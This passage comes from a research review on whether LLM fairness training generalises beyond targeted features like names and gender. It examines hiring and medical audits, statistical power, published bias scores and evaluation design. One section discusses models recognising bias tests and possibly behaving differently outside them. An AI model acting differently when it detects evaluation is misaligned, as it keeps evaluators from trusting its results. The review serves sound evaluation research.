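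Spanish fluency may not be a new feature. To check, Arcuschin and colleagues added fluency in one of four languages to the same résumés. Averaged over four models, Spanish raised the interview rate by 4.4 points, Mandarin by 2.4 and French by 1.0, while German made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that Spanish matters partly because it suggests the applicant's ethnicity. Spanish could also be more useful than French to an American employer. The evidence is thin, because each model was tested on only 200 pairs per language and no result remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The four models also did not include the one in which the search originally found the effect.

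The direction of the gender and race effects complicates the prediction that models are more sensitive to unfamiliar features. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, although they have no measurements from before training. If they are right, training against a bias taught the models to respond differently to the feature rather than to ignore it. A familiar feature could then have a larger effect than an unfamiliar one, even if training affects only the features it targets.

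### Formatting and hobbies on résumés

Several other hiring audits have tested features that fairness training probably doesn't target. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented six candidates for each of 17 occupations and wrote each résumé in five ways: with the original bullet points, in a wordier form, in paragraphs, polished in the style of AI writing, and with the kind of errors that file conversion introduces. An automatic check confirmed that the rewrites kept the required facts.

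Six small open models scored each résumé separately, and Chen and Xiao compared the scores of each pair of candidates for the same job. Changing the presentation changed the results of 28.5% to 45.6% of these comparisons. In Qwen2.5 7B, conversion errors had the largest effect (47.2%) and wordiness the smallest (25.2%). For two keyword-matching programs, only 4% and 5% of the results changed, because most of the key phrases stayed the same.

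These rates are far higher than any in ICE-Guard, but they are not directly comparable. Both candidates' résumés were changed in the same way, so a flip does not mean that a polished résumé beat a plain one. A change from a tie to a narrow preference also counts as a flip, and a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified by design. The audit included no name swaps or trivial edits for comparison, and models this unstable might have flipped almost as often after a change of name.

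Another unfamiliar feature is whether the evaluating model wrote the résumé. Starting from 2,245 résumés written by people, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) report in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* that a model's preference for its own writing can distort how it evaluates candidates.

*Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) did include familiar features, comparing gender, race and education across successive versions of several models. According to the summary in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, recent models showed less explicit bias about gender and race, but bias about educational background remained significant. This is close to what narrow learning predicts. However, education is often a legitimate consideration in hiring, so developers may have had good reason not to train models to ignore it.

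In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, eighteen models also chose between a résumé with a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, and the same résumé without it. The section moved the average win rate about 10 points away from 50%, while the gap between the most and least successful of eight demographic groups averaged 6.5 points. Including the section apparently mattered more than which group it suggested. But the section also adds information that might reasonably interest an employer, such as membership in a robotics club.

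Hobbies can also signal familiar features such as gender. The models in that study inferred gender and ethnicity from the section almost perfectly. Gemini 3 Flash could infer ethnicity from languages alone, and gender from activities, volunteering and hobbies. A model that seems sensitive to hobbies may therefore be responding to the gender they suggest.

A model that can infer a feature doesn't necessarily use it. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, kept the language line identical in 620 résumés and changed only the text on interests and community work. Nine open models identified the intended ethnic group 75.7% of the time. But when they scored the résumés, any common difference between minority and Anglo versions was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

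### Typos and tone in patients' messages

The best comparison of familiar and unfamiliar features in the same messages comes from medicine. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited patients' messages in nine ways, including changes to gender, tone and spelling. They chose cases in which gender was medically irrelevant. Four models answered the messages, and the researchers recorded whether each answer advised managing the problem at home, visiting a clinician or using a resource such as a test.

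Models vary their answers even when the message stays the same. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore asked about the original message several times and subtracted how often the advice changed across these repeats. The table gives the remaining difference in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

| Edit | Edited by | Manage at home | Visit a clinician | Use a resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
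| Colourful language | Llama 3 8B | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language | Llama 3 8B | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | Llama 3 8B | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Gender removed | Llama 3 8B | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Typos | Fixed rule | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Exclamation marks | Fixed rule | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Extra spaces | Fixed rule | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lower case | Fixed rule | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
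| All capitals | Fixed rule | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Gender's influence was neither unusually large nor unusually small. Swapping it affected advice about managing at home slightly more than typos did, and advice about seeing a clinician slightly less. The margins of error in the first column are mostly about three points, so the order of the middle rows means little. Colourful language is the only unfamiliar feature that clearly influenced all three kinds of advice more than gender did.

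Extra spaces resemble the trivial edits that Basu and Chakraborty used to measure noise. If the effect of extra spaces is also treated as noise here, swapping gender changed advice about managing at home only 1.4 points more than noise did, while colourful language changed it 6.5 points more.

How the researchers made the edits could explain part of this. In the first column, the four edits that Llama 3 8B wrote all have larger figures than the five that followed a fixed rule. A model that rewrites a message may change other details too. The colourful versions were also about 17 words longer than the originals on average, and a more dramatic description can make a symptom sound different. Rewriting a message without changing its gender or tone would have shown how much the rewriting itself mattered.

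Familiar and unfamiliar features can also interact. After the researchers added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. A test that changed only the patient's gender in clean text would miss this. The models were GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med, all now old.

### The order of candidates

Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, compared how demographic features and the order of candidates affect models' choices. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published the report. Twenty models chose between two people in 24 situations. Being chosen was good for the person in half of these, as with a promotion or a mortgage, and bad in the rest, as with a layoff or an eviction.

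When being chosen was good, the models picked the first candidate 57.2% of the time and the woman 56.4% of the time. Ethnicity had an extremely small effect, which disappeared when only the names indicated it. When being chosen was bad, the order effect was much weaker or absent, and the models picked the man slightly more often, 51.3% of the time.

Order therefore mattered about as much as gender and far more than ethnicity. Gender and ethnicity are both standard targets of fairness testing, so familiarity can't explain why gender had so much more influence than ethnicity. Researchers have also studied the effect of order on language models for years, and it counts as unfamiliar only because fairness training is unlikely to target it.

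The size of the order effect is somewhat uncertain. Rozado ran each comparison twice with the gender labels swapped, but apparently kept the two candidates' documents in the same positions. The estimate is therefore accurate only if the stronger document came first about half the time. This is a reasonable assumption with hundreds of pairs, but presenting each pair in both orders would have made it unnecessary.

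Forcing a model to choose can also create effects. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao had models compare résumés that differed only in a section on interests and community work. When the models had to choose, they mostly picked whichever résumé came first, and an apparent ethnic gap emerged, with one group selected at 0.39 times the rate of another. The gap vanished when ties were allowed, and seven of the nine models declared one at least 94% of the time. Rozado's candidates had different documents, so the models had more reason to prefer one. But some of those choices must have been close, and a small preference for women or for the first candidate could have decided them.

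### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison must use features that people agree are irrelevant. This is easy for extra spaces but much harder for style. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a system for screening résumés in Japan, includes concise writing and a consistent style among its criteria, based on advice to job-seekers there. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) treats style as irrelevant when rating call-centre staff. It varies identity, context and style in the same call transcripts, and counts it as an error if a model's rating changes when "I can help you with that" becomes "Let me see what I can do for you". Some managers would disagree that this is an error. One solution is to ask people who make such decisions which features should count, before testing any models.

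The edits must also be similar in size, since changing more words gives a model more chances to change its answer. A name swap changes one or two words, while changing the style can affect every sentence. Large edits also tend to change relevant facts. Arcuschin and colleagues dropped the prestige of an applicant's school from their hiring test because the edits often replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college. They also dropped résumé length because the short versions left out real achievements.

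When edits can't be the same size, each needs a noise control of its own size. Suppose a name swap flips 4% of decisions and a meaningless two-word edit flips 2%, while a switch to formal writing flips 9% and a meaningless sixty-word rewrite flips 7%. Each change is then 2 points above its control, although the switch to formal writing flips more than twice as many decisions as the name swap. None of these studies matched its controls to the size of its edits. Basu and Chakraborty used changes of punctuation or a single synonym as controls, whereas Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the same message.

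The choice of measure can also affect which kind of feature looks more important. A new layout may help one applicant and hurt another, producing many flips but little net effect, whereas a preference for women pushes most flips in the same direction. Unfamiliar features therefore tend to look more important in flip rates, which ICE-Guard reports, than in net effects, which Arcuschin and colleagues report. This may be one reason the two studies disagree. A fair comparison would report both measures and allow ties when candidates are equally good.

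Researchers should also choose the unfamiliar features before seeing any results. Audits routinely test race and gender, whatever their effect, but an unfamiliar feature usually attracts attention because someone found that it mattered. Comparing familiar features with only the most striking unfamiliar ones will make unfamiliar features seem more influential than they typically are.

Finally, a fair comparison requires knowing what the training covered. Results from Arcuschin and colleagues hint at how much this could matter. They tested QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which share a base model but had different later training, on loan applications. For QwQ-32B, they reported a 2.2-point preference for women but no effect of formal writing. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, they reported a 2.3-point preference for formal writing but no effect of gender. Effects this small could fall on either side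 of the significance threshold by chance, so the difference between the models may not be real.

Even with complete training records, researchers would have to measure the effects of names and formal writing in the same model before and after training that targeted only names, and see whether the effect of formal writing shrank, stayed the same or grew. Measuring only the finished model would not be enough, because formal writing may have had more influence than names before any fairness training began.

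## What a null result on a well-known probe tells an evaluator

Most evaluators can't measure a model before and after its fairness training. They have only the finished model and a few published tests, which it often passes. Suppose that swapping White- and Black-sounding names on 2,000 résumés produces no detectable difference in interview rates. This is good evidence that such names have little average effect on the model's decisions, at least for similar résumés and prompts. The result is useful to an employer who plans to use the model in exactly that way, even if the developer trained it on the same kind of test.

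A null result on the name test is much weaker evidence about dialect, hedging or a famous employer than about names. A model that ignores anything irrelevant would pass the test, but so would a model that learned to ignore only names.

### How far a pass should shift the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a pass should change an evaluator's opinion. If G is the hypothesis that the model is generally invariant and N the hypothesis that its training was narrow, then

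odds of G over N after a pass = odds before × P(pass | G) / P(pass | N).

Suppose a generally invariant model and a narrowly trained one would each pass the name test 90% of the time. A pass then leaves the evaluator's odds unchanged, because the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1. Now suppose the generally invariant model would pass a test on a held-out feature 80% of the time, and the narrowly trained one only 20%. A pass on that test multiplies the odds of general invariance by four, so an evaluator who began at 50% should move to 80%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real pass rates.

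The name test still helps rule out a third possibility, that the model's training did nothing about names. In the table, such a model passes the test 30% of the time, and the evaluator initially considers all three kinds of model equally likely.

| | Generally invariant | Narrowly trained | Still sensitive to names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing the name test (%) | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Chance of passing the held-out test (%) | 80 | 20 | 20 |
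| Probability after passing the name test (%) | 43 | 43 | 14 |
| Probability after passing both (%) | 75 | 19 | 6 |

A test on a held-out feature is informative only if narrowly trained models tend to fail it. If extra spaces hardly affect any model, passing a test of them is as uninformative as passing the name test. Two held-out tests also count as separate evidence only if they are reasonably different, so passing a second dialect test shouldn't multiply the odds by four again.

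### Names in a more realistic hiring prompt

A null result may not even hold for the same feature in a different setting. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started from two published set-ups in which an instruction against bias had worked well. They used four such instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of principles. One forbids both favouring historically disadvantaged groups and discriminating against them.

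In the simple version, a model received a résumé and decided whether to interview the candidate. With the instructions in place, the gap between Black and White candidates was under 2 percentage points in all four open models tested. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Using Meta's description, they found gaps of up to 11 points, as in Mistral Small 24B, where the gap had been 2 points.

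The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points with the same description when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models wrote brief reasoning first, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points for a single combination of model, context and instruction.

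Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description caused the gaps, but they were about as large after that language was deleted. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronoun changed, but it never mentioned race or gender in explaining those decisions.

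They also developed a remedy that works inside the model. Like Chand and colleagues, they found a direction u along which the activations for two groups, such as Black and White people, differ. Instead of removing the part of each activation v that lies along u, they changed v to

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. After the edit, every candidate has the same neutral value along u. The researchers did this for race and gender, at every token and in every layer.

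The edit worked across settings. Karvonen and Marks found the directions using short invented scenarios, yet the edit usually reduced the gaps on real résumés to under 1 point, and always to under 2.5. It also worked on anonymised résumés that mentioned an alumni group at either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. Before the edit, the models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. A college can also signal prestige and region, but an edit built from names probably wouldn't have reduced this gap unless race was part of the cause.

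The table shows the share of candidates each open model chose to interview and the change in its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| | Simple prompt (%) | Realistic prompt (%) | Realistic prompt, edited model (%) | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 86.9 | 39.7 | 32.9 | −0.10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95.2 | 79.6 | 79.3 | −0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.8 | 83.1 | 86.7 | −1.11 |
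| Gemma 3 12B | 85.6 | 53.5 | 67.0 | −3.71 |

The edit had a noticeable side effect in Gemma 3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates under the realistic prompt mainly to the removal of bias, but removing bias can't explain a rise of 13.5 points. If both groups had ended up somewhere between their old rates, closing an 11-point gap would have moved the average by at most 5.5 points.

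The first column also suggests why the simple test found so little. The models accepted nearly everyone, which left little room for a gap. Suppose a name shifts the log-odds of an interview, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a fixed amount. An 11-point gap at Mistral's realistic interview rate of 40% would shrink to about 5 points at its simple rate of 87%. The higher acceptance rate could then account for about 6 of the 9 points by which the two tests differed, and the rest would have to come from something else in the prompt. Rejecting nearly everyone also leaves little room for a gap. Karvonen and Marks had to substitute an older Claude model in the "top 10%" test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost all the candidates.

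They argue that if realistic details can bring back biases that developers have worked hard to remove, less scrutinised biases probably persist too. That is a reasonable guess, but they tested only race and gender, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

### Tests too small to find an effect

Many null results reflect a shortage of data. A test's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For a test of paired decisions like McNemar's, with the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs needed is about

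n = (1.96√p + 0.84√(p − d²))² / d²,

where p is the flip rate and d the net effect. Suppose a name flips 6% of decisions, 4.5% in favour of one group and 1.5% in favour of the other, for a net effect of 3 points. The formula gives about 520 pairs. Smaller effects require far more.

| Flip rate (%) | Net effect (points) | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 520 |
| 6 | 2 | 1,175 |
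| 6 | 1 | 4,700 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,040 |

The last row shows that noise increases the number of pairs a test needs. If the model flips twice as often for the same net effect, that number doubles. With only 100 pairs, a test would miss the 3-point effect in the first row more than three times out of four.

An auditor who makes many comparisons needs even more pairs. Vohra and Ravikiran made 36 comparisons. An auditor who does the same and divides the 5% threshold by 36 needs about 1,080 pairs per comparison to detect the same 3-point effect. Arcuschin and colleagues tested each feature on between 766 and 2,500 applications and found many effects of about this size.

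If 100 pairs produce four flips one way and two the other, the net effect is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to 6.8. An auditor could truthfully report "no significant difference" even though the data are compatible with a gap of nearly 7 points. To claim that an effect is negligible, the auditor should say beforehand how large an effect would matter, then show that the whole interval lies below that size in either direction. With 5,000 pairs and 150 flips in each direction, the interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.7, which would support a claim that any average effect is smaller than 1 point.

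### Effects that a large test can miss

If a name helps candidates for some jobs and hurts candidates for others equally, the net effect is zero, and adding more résumés to the audit won't reveal the bias. Reporting results separately for each type of job would reveal it, provided that each type has enough résumé pairs.

Refusals can also hide a model's choices. For example, a model might decline to judge either candidate in 800 of 1,000 pairs and, in the other 200, flip 24 times in favour of one group and 6 times in favour of the other. The net effect is 1.8 points across all pairs but 9 points among those the model answered. The 1.8-point figure describes what happens with this prompt, but the 9-point figure is a better guide to what might happen if an employer reworded the prompt so that the model stopped refusing. The newly answered cases could still differ from the old ones.

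A feature can also affect a model's probabilities without changing its answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography's gender from male to female reduced the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but swapping gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. Most biographies made the profession obvious, and the log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 between biographies, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer.

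An effect this small is harmless when the evidence is overwhelming, but it could matter in a close decision or when an employer ranks candidates by score. A hiring test should therefore include many borderline candidates. Including them would also have made Karvonen and Marks's simple test more sensitive.

### Comparing the edit with a paraphrase

An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and blame a feature for answer changes that any edit would have caused. Yang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, 919 medical exam questions about patients. When they swapped the patient's gender, the model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant.

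The main control is a paraphrase that changes about as much of the text as the edit under test, since the size of an edit affects a model's answers. For example, Llama 3.1 8B changed its advice about managing a problem at home in 6% of cases when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens in patients' messages, and in 14% when they changed 60%.

Yang and colleagues then re-examined MedPerturb, a collection of edited medical cases from the research group that studied typos and tone in patients' messages. They tested four edits on 100 cases, using two Llama models, three kinds of advice and five measures of change, for 120 tests. Only five showed a significantly larger effect than the matched paraphrase. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model, and none involved gender.

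Asking the same question repeatedly was a much weaker control than paraphrasing it. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, model and advice, the edit changed the answers significantly more than repetition did, but 12 of those 14 effects were no longer significant when compared with the paraphrase. Gourabathina and colleagues used repetition as their control in *The Medium is the Message*, so they may have attributed some effects of rewording to gender and tone.

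However, these comparisons are also null results, and 100 cases is a small sample. A paraphrase may also alter the meaning slightly, so a real effect has to be larger to stand out. In a separate test on 70 written scenarios, such as decisions about credit, changing a person's race shifted the log-odds of approval by up to 1.00, enough to change the odds by a factor of about 2.7. Yet none of the 14 demographic comparisons differed significantly from the paraphrases. Yang and colleagues advise interpreting such results as a failure to distinguish the effect from rewording, which leaves open whether the effect exists.

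A matched control also doesn't show whether the model ignores irrelevant features in general. A model that changes one medical answer in seven after a paraphrase is responding to the wording, which is an irrelevant feature.

### Scores that developers publish

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes results on BBQ. The right answer to an ambiguous BBQ question is always some form of "unknown", and the ideal bias score is zero.

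| | Accuracy, ambiguous (%) | Accuracy, disambiguated (%) | Bias, ambiguous | Bias, disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 100 | 89.9 | 0.03 | −0.91 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 82.1 | 0.02 | −2.00 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.9 | 84.1 | 0.10 | −1.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.6 | 72.4 | 0.55 | 1.77 |

Scores on the ambiguous half of the test are at or near the maximum, so that half can no longer distinguish between these models or show improvement in later ones. Scores on the disambiguated half have more room to improve, as Sonnet 5 got over a quarter of these questions wrong even though the text contained the answers.

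Anthropic says the scores are negative because the models were slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the right answer would confirm a stereotype. "Cannot be determined" is always correct on the ambiguous half, but it was wrong here. The models may have learned to be cautious around stereotypes more thoroughly than they learned to follow the evidence. The effect is small, though, and accuracy on these questions rose by nearly 6 points from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1.

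Anthropic also publishes a political bias test with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing viewpoints. Another Claude model judges whether the two responses in each pair are equally engaged and thorough. Mythos 5.1 was even-handed on 98.3% of pairs, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, so this test is close to its ceiling too. Anthropic reports refusals separately, at 2.1% of prompts, so they are less likely to mask a difference.

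Grading is another weak point. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when OpenAI's GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts, it sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed although one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) also reports Anthropic's acknowledgment that there is no consensus on how to measure political bias.

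To apply Bayes' rule to these scores, a reader would need to know what the models trained on. In its account of training, Anthropic describes the sources of text in general terms and says that later training aimed to match the values in a document called Claude's constitution, but it doesn't say whether that training included bias tests or which features it targeted. More is public about politics. According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, a trade-press article, the company has since early 2024 trained Claude to describe political views in a way that people who hold them would accept. Anthropic also says it instructs Claude to be even-handed in its consumer app. Claude's political scores are therefore good evidence that the company achieved something it was aiming for, but weak evidence about features it didn't target.

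All these figures are for the September models. Anthropic released their successors in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

OpenAI has published a more useful kind of disclosure, though about alignment in general. A week after releasing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company updated the card to clarify which alignment evaluations it had built after training. It also warned in the update that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". With a similar list for bias tests, evaluators would know which results came from questions the model could not have trained on.

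### Models that recognise a test

A model might also pass because it recognises the test and behaves differently outside it. OpenAI calls it "verbalized metagaming" when a model reasons about how someone will grade or reward it. OpenAI also advises readers to consider its findings on evaluation awareness when interpreting a lack of failures. This concerns evaluations in general, so it doesn't show that models recognise bias tests.

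BBQ would be easy for a model to recognise. Parrish and colleagues published its questions in 2021, and anyone can install the test as part of Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI evaluations. Anthropic's system card prints one of the questions with its answers. Training data drawn from recent web pages could easily include both the questions and discussions of what they measure.

Karvonen and Marks's results might also be partly due to models detecting that they were being tested, since a bare résumé with a warning about discrimination looks more like a test than a prompt full of company details does. They did not test this explanation, and the high interview rates already account for some of the difference. They note that when a model detects that it is being evaluated, evaluators may not be able to tell from its behaviour alone whether it is unbiased or merely complying.

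An evaluator can check the published score by writing new questions that measure the same thing but look nothing like the originals. If the model does much worse on them, and a matched control shows that rewording alone isn't the reason, the published score is a poor guide to the model's behaviour. The check can't show whether the model had memorised answers, recognised the test or learned a rule that applies only to one format. To distinguish these, the evaluator would need further evidence, such as whether the model's reasoning mentions a test and whether its answers change when the prompt says that the decision is real.

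### An evaluation that could show transfer

A better evaluation would start with a list of the features the developer trained the model to ignore. The evaluator would then draw up a longer list of other features that people in the field agree are irrelevant, perhaps with help from an automated search like that of Arcuschin and colleagues. A pilot study on models without this training would show which of these affect decisions. The evaluator would pick several of those at random, record the choice with a third party before testing, and keep it from the developer. Once the results are public, developers can train against those features, so later evaluations would need new ones.

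Evaluators should test each feature in several forms, because a model can ignore one form and respond to another, as tests of explicit and implicit bias have shown. Relying on a single form can also distort the measurement. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (2026), Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues put racial labels into sentences such as "A ___ cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics." Across many models, the label "White" made positive or neutral text unusually likely to be classified as negative.

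Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that this happens because American writers usually state a person's race only when the person isn't White, so "White cartoonist" is an odd phrase. If a model was biased against Black people and also responded less favourably to the odd phrase, the two effects could cancel, and the null result would conceal a real bias. Probes that signal race through names, colleges or dialect have different problems, so agreement between several kinds of probe is much stronger evidence than a good score on one.

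Every edit also needs a matched control. The prompts should resemble real use, with enough borderline cases that the model accepts perhaps half of the candidates. The evaluator should report flip rates, net effects with confidence intervals, and refusals. If the model's answer probabilities are available, measuring shifts in them would catch effects too small to change many decisions. Otherwise, the evaluator can estimate the probabilities by asking each question many times.

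The test should include cases where the feature is relevant, for the same reason that tests of hints need correct hints as well as wrong ones. Spanish fluency should help an applicant for a bilingual post but not an applicant for a job that uses only English. A model that ignores Spanish fluency in both cases hasn't learned to judge relevance.

Finally, the evaluator needs results from before and after the training, and from a copy of the model given the same amount of training on something unrelated. The invented figures below illustrate this for a model trained to ignore names. They are differences in interview rates, in percentage points.

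| | Before training | After unrelated training | After training on names |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-sounding name | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Formal writing (held out) | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Spanish, English-only job (held out) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Spanish, bilingual job | 20 | 20 | 19 |

The influence of formal writing falls by 3 points, but unrelated training accounts for 1 of them, so training on names accounts for 2. If the model had learned to ignore only names, the last column would show about 4 for both held-out features. If training on names had shifted bias onto those features, it would show more than 4. A fall from 20 points to 8 in the bottom row would mean the model had started to disregard useful information.

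An outside auditor can do most of this work alone, but can't compare a commercial model before and after training, because only the developer has the earlier versions and can train the control. Researchers can run the whole experiment on open models today, since they can choose the training examples themselves.
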